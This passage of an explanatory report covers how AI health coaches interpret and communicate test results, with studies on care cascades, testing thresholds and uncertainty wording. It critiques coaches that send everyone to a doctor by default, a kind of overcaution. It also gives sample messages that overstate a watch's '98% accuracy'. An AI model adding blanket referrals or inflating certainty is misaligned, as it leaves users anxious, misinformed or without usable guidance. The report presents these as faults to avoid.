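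| Seek urgent care | The person has a danger sign or a dangerous value | Where to go now, without waiting for more analysis |

Repeating a test is often the cheapest way to identify a false positive. In the earlier example, a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% gave 585 positive results, of which 90 were correct. If all 585 people take the test again and its errors are independent, 81 ill people and about 25 healthy ones will test positive twice. The positive predictive value rises from 15% to about 77%, but the second test misses nine more people who are ill.

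Böttcher and Felder (2025) acknowledge in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* that test errors often aren't independent. If a man's liver enzymes are high because he lifts weights every evening, a second sample taken after another workout will probably be high too. The coach should suggest changing whatever might have distorted the first result before retesting. It should also say beforehand what result would count as reassuring, because someone who keeps testing until a normal result appears will eventually get one, even with a real disease.

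Doctors often repeat tests. In a UK audit, *Exploration of reasons for primary care testing (the Why Test study)*, they requested repeat blood tests for 13.4% of patients and follow-on X-rays or other imaging for 2.7%. *When Numbers Lie*, a case report, describes a patient who received a blood transfusion and an urgent endoscopy for a falsely low haemoglobin result before the test was repeated. The endoscopy found nothing. The doctors had acted reasonably, since the result suggested a dangerous bleed. A coach should respond to such a result by advising a same-day repeat through a clinician, even if the user feels fine.

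When an AI health coach suggests watching for changes, it should say which change calls for a doctor, for example, "See a doctor if you can feel a lump in your neck." If it only says "Keep an eye on it," an anxious person may check every day and a relaxed person may never check.

### What follow-up leads to

The downsides of a needless test include any follow-up care it leads to. In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) questioned 376 US internists (doctors who treat adults). Of these, 99.4% had seen an incidental finding set off a care cascade, a series of further tests or treatments. About 91% had seen a cascade uncover something important and treatable, and 94% had seen one that uncovered nothing of the kind. More doctors saw fruitless cascades at least monthly (31%) than useful ones (15%).

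About 87% of the doctors said that cascades had harmed their patients. Most meant worry, the burden of treatment or expense, but 16% of all the doctors reported physical harm. When the doctors described their most recent case, 82% of the cascades that found something important had also harmed the patient or the doctor. Harm to a doctor could mean frustration or wasted time.

The survey's response rate was 45%, and doctors with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer. The survey also can't show how often one test starts a cascade, but insurance claims can. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) compared 12,408 Americans who had an ECG before cataract surgery with 97,775 who didn't. All were 66 or older and had no known heart disease. Routine tests before cataract surgery don't make it safer.

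In the next 90 days, 16% of the ECG group had at least one heart test, specialist visit or treatment that the ECG could have led to. Some of this care would have happened anyway, so the researchers subtracted the comparison group's rate. That left 5 to 11 extra events per 100 people, depending on how they counted heart tests done before the operation. The extra care cost up to $565 per person, or about $35 million a year across Medicare, more than ten times the cost of the ECGs themselves.

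*Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method for 75,275 healthy people who attended Medicare's annual wellness visit. *Association of Low-Value Testing With Subsequent Health Care Use and Clinical Outcomes* (Bouck, Calzavara and colleagues, 2020) studied low-risk patients at annual check-ups in Ontario. It matched each person who had a needless test with one who didn't, based on age, sex, income, region and details of the doctor's practice. The ECG comparison alone had 122,843 pairs.

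| Test | Extra follow-up within about 90 days, per 100 people tested |
|---|---|
| ECG before cataract surgery, US | 5 to 11 events |
| ECG at a wellness visit, US | 6.1 events |
| Urine test at a wellness visit, US | 5.4 events |
| TSH test at a wellness visit, US | None |
| ECG at a check-up, Ontario | 5.5 people had a heart ultrasound, 4.5 a stress test and 1.9 a cardiology visit |
| Chest X-ray at a check-up, Ontario | 2.0 people had a CT scan and 0.9 a specialist visit |

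After the wellness visits, the extra care cost only about $10 per person for an ECG and $7 for a urine test. The $10 figure is lower than the $565 figure at least partly because it leaves out hospital stays, and a few of those can greatly raise an average.

The TSH result suggests that a thyroid test rarely starts a cascade, which is good news for user A. But most people in that group probably had normal TSH levels, and the researchers couldn't see whose levels were abnormal. The most likely cascade after a slightly high TSH is another blood test followed by a daily tablet. This study would have missed that, because its main analysis left out repeat TSH tests and its claims data didn't cover ordinary prescriptions.

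In Ontario, the ECGs had no detectable effect on deaths within a year (0.14% with an ECG, 0.15% without), but a year is too short to rule out a later benefit. Women who had a needless cervical smear were about 40% less likely to die that year, and people who had a chest X-ray were about twice as likely to die. Neither test could plausibly change healthy people's risk of death that much so quickly, so the matched groups must have differed in ways the records didn't capture. Doctors may therefore have ordered some of the extra scans because they suspected a problem, rather than because of the first test.

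Abnormal results lead to follow-up even when nobody orders a scan. *Liver function tests in patients with hypertension in primary care* estimates that 1,000 liver tests in people with high blood pressure would produce 261 false positives, 496 extra consultations and 26 referrals, or about two consultations for each false positive.

### When another test is worth doing

A test is worth doing if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this idea into a formula for the testing threshold, the probability of disease above which a test is worth doing. They also defined a higher threshold, above which a doctor should treat without testing, but a coach that can't prescribe rarely needs it.

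Let $p$ be the probability that the person has the disease. TPR is the true positive rate (the sensitivity), and FPR is the false positive rate (one minus the specificity). $B$ is the net benefit of treating a sick person, $R$ is the harm of treating a healthy one, and $T$ is the harm of the test itself. The test helps by finding disease, which is worth $p \times \text{TPR} \times B$ on average. It harms by flagging healthy people and through its own burden, which costs $(1-p) \times \text{FPR} \times R + T$. Setting the two equal and solving for $p$ gives

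$$\text{testing threshold} = \frac{\text{FPR} \times R + T}{\text{FPR} \times R + \text{TPR} \times B}$$

Suppose FPR is 0.05, TPR is 0.9, $R$ is 10, $T$ is 0.2 and $B$ is 50. The units are arbitrary, because only the ratios matter. The threshold is then 0.7 divided by 45.5, or 1.5%.

If 10,000 people who each have a 2% chance of disease take the test, it detects 180 of the 200 who are ill, a benefit of 9,000. It also flags 490 healthy people, a harm of 4,900, and the testing adds a harm of 2,000. The benefit exceeds the total harm by 2,100, as expected when the chance of disease is above the threshold.

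Overdiagnosis can reverse this conclusion. If half of the detected cases would never have caused trouble, and treating those cases yields −10 each instead of 50, the average benefit falls to 20. The total benefit from the 180 detected cases is then 3,600, which is less than the harm of 6,900. The threshold for testing rises to 3.8%, so a person with a 2% chance of disease should no longer have the test, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

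| Change to the first example | Testing threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| The test itself is harmless ($T$ = 0) | 1.1% |
| Treating a healthy person does twice the harm ($R$ = 20) | 2.6% |
| Half of detected disease is overdiagnosed ($B$ = 20) | 3.8% |
| Both of the last two changes | 6.3% |
| Prompt treatment often saves a life ($B$ = 500) | 0.16% |
| Treatment doesn't help ($B$ = 0) | No probability is high enough |

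A one in 500 chance of disease is enough to justify a test when prompt treatment saves lives, but even certainty about the disease wouldn't justify a test whose only purpose is to start a treatment that doesn't help.

### How unsure the inputs are

Studies of a test's accuracy supply TPR and FPR, though the people studied are often sicker than a coach's users. The probability $p$ can come from how common the disease is or from a risk calculator. $B$ and $R$ are harder to estimate. Böttcher and Felder measure them in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. They then include the cost of treatment and convert the years into money, which requires deciding how much a healthy year is worth. For a coach's users, $R$ should also include the cascade, since a healthy person with a false positive is more likely to have a scan or biopsy than a full course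 of treatment.

Doctors themselves differ widely in how likely a disease must be before they test for it. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn gave 200 clinicians invented cases with randomly varied probabilities of disease (*A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, 2015). US doctors began testing for influenza at a probability of 4.5%, and Swiss doctors at 32%. The researchers suggest that differences between the two health systems may explain the gap.

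Calculation doesn't settle the matter either. De Rooij and colleagues report that formulas put the threshold for treating tuberculosis at a probability of about 2% to 3%, while most doctors say they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors mind causing harm more than failing to prevent it. In a Rwandan study, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

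Patients' values also matter. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a term for how much a person dislikes the harms of treatment compared with the harms of disease. It also notes that the original formula doesn't fit conditions defined by their outcomes. For example, a user with high LDL cholesterol already knows the number and wants to avoid a heart attack. Treatment is then worthwhile if the risk of a heart attack exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of heart attacks it prevents. If a drug seriously harmed one person in 100 and prevented a quarter of heart attacks, the break-even risk would be 4% for someone who considers the drug's harm as bad as a heart attack, and 2% for someone who considers it half as bad.

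A coach can still use the formula to check whether the uncertainty matters. Using the table's inputs without the two extreme cases, the threshold ranges from about 1% to 6%. A user with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disease is below this whole range, and a user with a 30% chance is above it. For someone at 3%, whether their chance exceeds the threshold depends on judgements that they should make themselves, preferably with a doctor.

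Developers shouldn't assume that a language model will do this weighing correctly. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify 768 women's risk of diabetes as high or low. They told the models how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse, using three phrasings. A model should classify more women as high-risk as the stated harm of a missed case rises, and fewer as the stated harm of a false alarm rises. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing responded correctly in both directions. The four were Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, well behind those in today's coaches, but the test is easy to repeat on a newer one. For common results, it would be safer to have clinicians set the thresholds in advance than to have the model set them in each conversation.

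### "Consult your doctor" as a default

Many coaches avoid the problem by telling everyone to see a doctor. *Wellness testing in blood donation* (Jacobs, Raza and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented vignette to show how this can fail. A 45-year-old woman gives blood and gets a free panel of tests. An automated message flags her liver enzymes as abnormal and tells her to follow up with her doctor, but she doesn't have one. The blood centre sends her to the testing company, which tells her to consult a healthcare provider. After three weeks, two emergency visits and growing anxiety, a repeat test is normal. Recent exercise had raised the first result.

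Each organisation in the vignette passed the decision on without making it easier. The message left out how abnormal the result was, how soon she should act and what a doctor might do. A coach could have asked about jaundice, dark urine, alcohol, medicines and supplements, and then about exercise. If nothing else looked worrying and the rise was small, it could have suggested repeating the test after a week without hard workouts.

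There are still good reasons for a coach to send users to a doctor by default. A coach can't feel an abdomen, listen to a heart or notice that someone looks ill. It may lack much of the medical record, and users may leave out the symptom that matters most. A needless appointment usually wastes some time and money, while a missed cancer or blood clot can be fatal. Companies also have legal reasons to refer people to doctors.

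This argument is strongest when a doctor can add something, such as an examination or a prescription. It is weaker when the visit's only purpose is to pass on responsibility, because the appointment may lead to further testing. Ganguli and colleagues found that, among US internists who had recently pursued an incidental finding, 44% did so because of local norms, 31% because they feared a lawsuit and 20% because the patient asked. A healthy person who arrives frightened by a flagged result can easily leave with a referral for a scan.

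The default also loses its meaning with repetition. A user who sees the same sentence under a vitamin D result and a dangerous potassium result can't tell which one requires a phone call today.

### What a useful referral contains

A referral should help both the user and the doctor. Two thirds of the doctors in the same survey thought that evidence-based next steps printed on lab and scan reports would limit the harm from cascades. A coach can offer something similar by including four things:

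- *The reason.* The actual result, how far it is from the relevant limit, and why it needs a doctor.
- *The time frame.* Today, within a week or at the next routine visit, and what would make it more urgent.
- *The question to ask.* One that the doctor can answer, such as "Could my new medicine have raised this?"
- *What would cancel it.* For example, a normal repeat test before the appointment.

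For the blood donor, the reason for the referral would be a small rise in liver enzymes after exercise, and the time frame would be a few weeks. She could ask whether she needs more tests if the repeat test is still high. If it is normal, she could cancel the visit. The coach should also tell her where she can get the repeat test without a regular doctor, such as a walk-in clinic or community health centre, because otherwise the referral would help her no more than the automated message did.

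### Next steps for users A, B and C

**User A should repeat the measurement.** His coach should first ask about marked tiredness, feeling cold, constipation and medicines that affect the thyroid, such as lithium or amiodarone. Any of these would be a reason to see a doctor sooner. If none apply, he can repeat the TSH test in about three months, together with a free thyroxine test, at the same lab, in the morning and when he isn't ill. A home kit that doesn't give a numerical result would not be suitable.

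The repeat test is meant to catch the less likely possibility that his thyroid is really failing, which treatment does help. It isn't meant to lead to treatment at a level of 4.8.

- If both results are normal, the matter ends, and he doesn't need to track his TSH every few months.
- If TSH is still slightly high and free thyroxine is normal, he can discuss it at a routine visit. NICE suggests checking untreated people every two to three years, or yearly if something else points to thyroid disease.
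- If TSH is 10 or more, or free thyroxine is low, he should book an appointment within a few weeks.

If User B has chest pain, trouble breathing or signs of a stroke, or has fainted, he should call an ambulance. If he feels well and his pulse is still irregular, he should sit still, record a 30-second ECG on his watch and save it. How soon he needs a doctor depends on the result.

If his alert has only an 8% chance of being right, as calculated earlier, a positive ECG would raise that chance to about 55%, and a negative one would lower it to about 1%. Premature beats could cause errors in both the pulse sensor and the ECG software, so the true shift is probably smaller.

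After a positive or unclear recording, he should see a doctor within a week, bring the tracing and ask whether it really shows atrial fibrillation. If it does, he should ask what could have caused it at 35. He shouldn't start aspirin or any other blood thinner on his own. If the recording is normal and he made it while his pulse was irregular, he can wait and see whether the alert returns. A second alert, or a close relative who died suddenly at a young age, would be reason enough to book an appointment.

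If his pulse has already settled or his watch can't record an ECG, a routine appointment within a couple of weeks makes sense. He can ask whether a standard ECG is enough or he needs to wear a monitor for longer. His alert gives him a stronger reason to have an ECG than the symptom-free people in Ontario had, but he should know that further heart tests may follow.

**User C should skip the ultrasound and watch for specific changes.** Noisy breathing or a fast-growing lump in the neck would need urgent care. She has neither, and her nodule is well below the 15 mm threshold for her age. She should keep the report, make sure it is in her doctor's records and mention it at her next routine visit. She should book an earlier appointment if she can feel a lump, is hoarse for more than a few weeks or has trouble swallowing. The nodule is no reason to buy another whole-body MRI next year.

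An ultrasound done for reassurance can lead to a biopsy or surgery. *Evaluating the Total Healthcare Cost of Inappropriately Ordered Thyroid Ultrasounds* estimates that 546 unjustified scans led to about 56 biopsies and 22 thyroid operations, or roughly one operation for every 25 people scanned. The researchers applied rates from a larger group that also included justified scans, so the true numbers may be lower. But for a small thyroid cancer, $B$ in the formula may also be close to zero or even negative.

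If her report recommends an ultrasound anyway, C should first ask whether the radiologist saw something suspicious. If the recommendation only reflects a blanket policy, she can show her doctor the size threshold and ask whether there is any reason not to follow it.

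## Wording the message

User A's coach will advise him to repeat the TSH test in about three months. If it adds only that his result is "uncertain", he won't know whether the uncertainty is about the lab, his thyroid or the software.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

Coaches tend to blur four uncertainties, each with its own remedy.

| What is uncertain | A phrase for it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
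| Whether the measurement is right | "TSH can differ by half between two tests even when the thyroid hasn't changed." | A repeat test under the same conditions |
| What the result means for this person | "Your irregular pulse could be atrial fibrillation or extra beats, which are often harmless." | An ECG, an examination or more history |
| Whether treatment helps | "Tablets probably won't make you feel better at this level. Their effect on the heart is less clear." | Trials in people like the user |
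| Whether the model is right | "I read your nodule as 8 mm. Please check the report, because my advice depends on it." | The original report, or a clinician |

A sentence such as "results may be inaccurate, so consult a professional" covers all four doubts without explaining any of them. Users also can't tell from it which doubts they can do something about. User A can repeat his blood test, but repeating it won't show whether levothyroxine protects the heart. If the coach has misread 18 mm as 8 mm, asking it again may produce the same mistake.

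GRADE uses "moderate certainty" to rate evidence about actions, so the phrase is wrong for a noisy measurement or a model's uncertainty about its own answer.

### Ranges and vague words

A coach should usually put a number on uncertainty when it can. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. One version gave UK unemployment as 1,484,000 people. Some readers saw only that figure, some also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, and others read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

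On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 standard deviations (Cohen's d) and the vague sentence by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number.

Adding just the word "estimated" did not make readers think the number was more uncertain. Making the range twice as wide didn't either, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. So a coach that tells user A "the reference change value is 51%" still has to explain that his two results may not really differ.

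Van der Bles and colleagues also tested a range on the BBC News website. The 1,531 participants trusted an unemployment rate of "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" about as much as a plain 3.9%. A later paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, again found that mentioning uncertainty without giving a range lowered the perceived trustworthiness of information more than a range did.

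Lower trust isn't always bad. If A trusts his 41% rise a little less after learning how much TSH varies, he has understood the result. The vague sentence, however, doesn't tell him how much less to trust it. The experiments were about official statistics and didn't test statements about the quality of evidence, such as "the trials are weak".

Words for probabilities can also mislead people. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, reports that people's average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%, and of "common" from 34% to 71%. On European drug labels, a "rare" side effect affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, pooled ten randomised trials and also found that verbal terms made people overestimate the risk of side effects. In the first review, most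 people preferred numbers, alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 samples that covered preferences. When a coach uses both, the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* favours putting the number first, because readers then vary less in how they interpret the word.

### Counting people instead of quoting percentages

Percentages can mislead too, especially when the reader has to combine several. Natural frequencies, which count people in a group, are easier to combine. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students interpreting test results got 7% of the answers right when given probabilities and 45% when given natural frequencies. In one task, the figures were 1% and 59%.

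That is a large improvement, but future doctors still got more than half of the answers wrong. A coach shouldn't ask its users to do this exercise. The food safety guidance recommends directly stating the frequency people want to know. For the test described earlier (90% sensitivity, 95% specificity), if 1% of people like the user have the disease, the coach would say "about 15 of every 100 people with this result have the disease".

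Counts also help people judge treatments. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, compared ways of describing what statins do and concluded that natural frequencies were probably best. A healthy 30-year-old can judge whether a daily tablet is worth it if the coach says that statins prevent about 11 heart attacks, strokes or artery procedures among 1,000 low-risk people over five years. "Cuts your risk by a fifth" sounds impressive but doesn't tell him how many people like him benefit.

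A message should state every risk using the same group size. Many people misunderstand "1 in 8" when it appears beside "1 in 20". Ancker, Benda and colleagues also found, in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, that the "1 in X" format changes how people perceive and feel about a risk.

A coach also needs a source for any number it gives. The 8% chance that user B's alert is right is based on a hypothetical watch, so his coach shouldn't tell him that "8 of every 100" such alerts are correct.

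### Tables and marked thresholds

A fact box is a small table that compares the benefits and harms of two options. This one uses figures from the ARTESiA trial, whose patients were much older than B, so it wouldn't suit him.

| Per 10,000 people over one year | Aspirin | Apixaban |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes and similar clots | 124 | 78 |
| Major bleeds | 94 | 171 |

Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 UK adults information about antibiotics for ear infections or about flu vaccines. Half saw the facts in a table called a fact box, and half saw the same facts as text. The fact box improved scores on 12 comprehension questions by 0.39 standard deviations, and it helped people at every level of education and numeracy. Six weeks later, the advantage in recall had shrunk to 0.12. The format made no difference to trust, to how informed people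 felt or to the treatment they would recommend to a relative. A coach should show the fact box again when the decision comes up, because few users will remember it.

For a single blood test, the most useful addition to the standard range may be a marker showing where doctors start to worry. In *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018) asked 1,618 US adults to imagine that three test results were their own. Everyone saw each result on a line that marked the standard range, and some also saw a threshold labelled "Many doctors are not concerned until here".

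| Result shown | Would contact a doctor urgently or go to hospital, plain line | Same, with the extra marker |
|---|---|---|
| ALT (a liver enzyme) of 80 | 55.8% | 34.7% |
| Creatinine (a kidney test) of 2.2 | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Platelets of 135 | 50.0% | 44.2% |

The difference for platelets could be due to chance. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a 2026 review, also found that visual displays generally reduce needless urgency, though not always.

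A marker in the wrong place can do harm. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues treated a creatinine of 2.2 mg/dL as near normal and put the threshold at 3.0. That may suit someone whose doctor has followed the same level for years. In a person with no known kidney disease, 2.2 would usually mean that the kidneys had lost at least half their function, and the person would need prompt medical attention. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold should depend on the patient and on whether the finding is new. A coach should use a marker only when a guideline or a clinician provides one that fits the user. For A, it can use the TSH of 10 at which NICE advises doctors to consider treatment.

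### Warnings about the model itself

Most chatbots warn users about errors with a line such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that compared that line with fuller warnings. In the experiment, 500 US adults all read the same five health conversations with a chatbot. For 116 of them, the only warning was the usual line at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each of which described one risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it.

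The cards lowered trust in language models from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (d = −0.45). Cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how the models work had no clear effect. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a model. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 with the usual line, a difference that could be due to chance.

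At the start, people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most certain about when to use them. The cards brought this group closer to better-informed participants. Only people who already understood the models gained confidence from the cards, while people who don't enjoy analytical thinking lost some.

In their written comments, many participants resolved to verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Zhou and colleagues suggest tying each stated limit to something the user can do. They didn't test this, and they measured participants' confidence, not their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. The change is still sensible, because user C can act on "I have only the written report, so ask the radiologist whether your lymph nodes looked normal" more easily than on a general warning.

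Some designers would rather have the model score its own uncertainty. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw a score for the whole answer (output level), a score for each step of the reasoning (relation level), or red shading on words the model was unsure of (token level). Everyone could check the answers using links or a web search.

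| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| For the whole answer | 65.7% | No clear change | No clear change | 61.7% |
| For each step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| For single words | 73.0% | No clear change | No clear change | 64.8% |

No display improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often. Scoring each step was supposed to encourage checking, but it made people check less. One participant in the step-scoring group saw no need to verify because the AI had already summarised the key information.

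The scores may be partly to blame, because language models often give high confidence scores to wrong answers. The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, and newer models' scores may be more accurate. Even so, a coach shouldn't display "90% confident" unless its developer has checked that about 90% of answers with that score are right.

Ordinary words may work better for expressing doubt. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." had a smaller effect. This fits van der Bles's finding that vague doubt lowers trust. Lower trust helps when an answer is wrong but does harm when it is right, so a coach should save such phrases for points it has a specific reason to doubt.

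### Can people understand overdiagnosis?

A false alarm is easy to explain. Overdiagnosis is harder because people have to accept that a real cancer might never have harmed them, and some doctors think that is too much for a short conversation.

Hersch, Barratt and colleagues (2015), in *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection*, tested a decision aid with 879 Australian women aged 48 to 50 who were deciding about breast screening. All the women received information on deaths prevented and false positives, and half also received an explanation of overdiagnosis. About three weeks later, 24% of the women who had read the explanation made an informed choice, compared with 15% of the others. A choice counted as informed if the woman had adequate knowledge and her intention matched her attitude to screening.

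Half of the women who had read about overdiagnosis understood the concepts well enough to choose, compared with 19% of those who had not. The 24% success rate came from a test that also included numbers, so it supports the sceptics less than it seems to. *Informing women about overdetection in breast cancer screening* reports that after two years, 34% of the first group still had adequate conceptual knowledge, compared with 20% of the others.

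Doctors may also fear that such explanations will put people off useful screening. Fewer of the women who had read about overdiagnosis initially intended to be screened (74% against 87%), but over the next two years 55% of them had screening, compared with 56% of the others. An Italian trial, *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice*, also found almost equal attendance (84% and 83%), although its decision aid raised awareness of overdiagnosis from 25% to 38%. More than half of the 2,119 women in that trial didn't complete it, so its figures for awareness are less reliable than Hersch's.

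A coach can explain overdiagnosis in two sentences: "Some small thyroid cancers never cause trouble, but doctors can't tell which ones. If they treat all of them, some people have operations they didn't need." It should avoid saying "the test might be wrong", which describes a false positive and encourages people to get another test.

### Dropping the word "cancer"

Some researchers want to rename low-risk cancers so that fewer people rush into treatment. *Impact of diagnostic labels and management benefit to harms information* (Bell, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,340 Australian men to imagine a low-risk finding on a prostate biopsy, and 1,435 women to imagine that their partner had one. The study varied the name of the finding and whether people saw the chances of the cancer spreading and of erection, bladder and bowel problems under each option. The table shows the share who preferred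 surgery or radiotherapy to monitoring.

| Name for the finding | Men, options only | Men, with numbers | Women, options only | Women, with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 16.5% | 12.5% | 27.4% | 17.1% |
| Neoplasm | 12.6% | 7.3% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Lesion | 14.3% | 15.3% | 15.8% | 18.5% |

Calling the condition a "neoplasm" and giving the numbers reduced the preference for treatment most, by 9 percentage points in men and 13 in women. Changing the name alone had uncertain effects, except that women chose treatment less often for a "lesion", and that effect disappeared when they also saw the numbers. Most people preferred monitoring whatever the name, so fear of the word "cancer" drove only a minority of choices.

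Studies of how the name for thyroid cancer affects treatment choices are less convincing than they look. Xanthos (2026), in *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, reviews one in which 550 Australians considered the same condition under three names. They chose to have the whole thyroid removed 19.6% of the time for "papillary thyroid cancer" and 10.5% for "papillary lesion". But everyone saw all three names, which may have exaggerated the contrast. When only the first name each person saw is counted, 32% chose some kind of surgery for "cancer" and 24% for "lesion", a difference that could be due to chance. *Early Diagnosis of Low-Risk Papillary Thyroid Cancer Results Rather in Overtreatment* describes another survey, in which 1,068 people considered a small thyroid nodule found by accident. The word "cancer" influenced their choices whatever they were told about the risk of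 the nodule growing or returning.

User C's coach should say "nodule", because nobody has diagnosed cancer. If a biopsy finds cancer, the coach should use the pathologist's name for it and explain the outlook. Pathologists stopped calling one type of thyroid tumour a cancer, partly because all 109 patients in a study were free of disease a median of 13 years after surgery. They based that decision on evidence about the disease, and a coach shouldn't rename a diagnosis to keep a user calm.

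### Does hedging make people ignore danger?

Someone who reads "this may be nothing" might stay at home while having a heart attack. The harm-anchor study is somewhat reassuring. The extra marker made people react less to mild results, but an ALT of 360 felt about as urgent with it (5.32 out of 6) as without it (5.44). However, participants were imagining their results, and none of the experiments above involved someone with chest pain deciding whether to call for help.

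A coach can avoid most of the problem by being open about its doubt over the diagnosis while giving a clear instruction, for example: "I can't tell whether this is a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers which found that frightening messages generally work, and work better when they also tell people how to respond.

### An order for the message

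The experiments provide fairly good evidence that numbers, ranges and tables help people understand better than vague words do. It is much less clear that better wording changes what people do. Ancker and colleagues reach the same conclusion. In Hersch's trial, women's intentions changed but their attendance didn't. The harm-anchor and renaming studies measured only intentions. Xanthos describes a trial of 238,886 adults in which researchers added a note to spine scan reports saying how common such findings are in people without pain. The note went to doctors and made no clear difference to how much spine care patients had over the next year.

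With that caution, a coach can put its message in this order:

1. *The next step.* One action, with a time frame.
2. *The reason.* The actual result and the limit that matters for this person.
3. *The strength of the evidence.* What researchers know, and what they don't.
4. *What would change the advice.* New symptoms, a different result or a mistake in what the coach has read.

Danger signs come before all of these if the coach hasn't already ruled them out. Otherwise, the step comes first, because some users will stop reading after a sentence or two and because the people who read Zhou's warnings were left cautious but unsure what to do. This order is a judgement, since none of the experiments compared one order with another. Choosing one step also avoids mixing several instructions in a response. CARE-Bench, a test of medical language models, found this fault.

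### Messages for users A, B and C

A poor message to user A might read:

> Your TSH has jumped 41% and is now abnormal. This may indicate a failing thyroid. There is some uncertainty around these results, and AI can make mistakes, so please consult your doctor.

A better one, once he has told the coach that he has no symptoms and takes no medicines:

> I suggest repeating your TSH test in about three months, in the morning and at the same lab, and adding a free thyroxine test. Your result was 4.8, just above your lab's limit of 4.6. It was 3.4 last time, but TSH can differ by half between two tests even when the thyroid hasn't changed. Good trials suggest that tablets wouldn't make you feel better at this level. The evidence about the heart is weaker. Doctors in England start to consider treatment when TSH reaches 10 on two tests. I'd suggest seeing a doctor sooner if you become unusually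 tired, cold or constipated. Could you also check both numbers against your lab reports, in case I've misread them?

The 41% figure was correct, but it suggested a change in his thyroid when the difference could be ordinary variation. "Abnormal" didn't make clear which limit he had crossed, so the better version gives both his lab's limit and the much higher limit for treatment. It also replaces "some uncertainty" with separate statements about the measurement, the treatment and the coach's own reading, and the disclaimer with something he can check in a minute.

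User B's watch has just reported an irregular pulse. A poor message:

> Your sensor data shows atrial fibrillation (98% accuracy), which greatly increases your risk of stroke. You could try to relax, avoid caffeine, monitor your symptoms and seek medical attention if you're concerned.

A better one:

> Call an ambulance now if you have chest pain, trouble breathing, slurred speech or weakness on one side, or have fainted. If you have none of these symptoms but your pulse is still irregular, sit still, record a 30-second ECG on your watch and save it. The alert could mean atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, or extra beats, which are often harmless. In one large study, a heart monitor found atrial fibrillation in 34 of every 100 people who wore one after an alert. Nobody has a reliable figure for healthy men of 35. If the ECG shows atrial fibrillation or is unclear, see a doctor within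 a week and bring the recording. If it's normal, wait and see whether the alert returns. If your pulse has already settled, book a routine appointment in the next couple of weeks.

The watch detected an irregular pulse, not atrial fibrillation, so the stroke warning was premature. The 98% figure comes from the Fitbit Heart Study and applies to simultaneous readings, so it greatly overstates how much B can trust a first alert. The poor version also gave him four instructions and left him to decide whether he was "concerned".

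Lee and Calvo (2026), in *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents*, warn that phrases like "the sensor says" make a guess sound like a fact. They also point out that an alert, unlike an answer to a question, can arrive when someone is busy or already anxious. They suggest that a coach ask about exercise, coffee or a stressful meeting before it interprets a reading, and let the user correct the interpretation. For B, those questions should wait until he has ruled out the danger signs. Their proposal to show less data when a coach detects anxiety is riskier, because the coach could mistake B's racing heart for anxiety and hide a reading he needs to see. They haven't tested these design ideas.

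For user C, the poor message reassures and alarms her at once:

> Great news! Your thyroid nodule is almost certainly benign, so there's nothing to worry about. But cancer can't be ruled out, so you may want an ultrasound for peace of mind.

A better one, once the coach knows that she has no symptoms, no family history of thyroid cancer and no past radiation to her neck:

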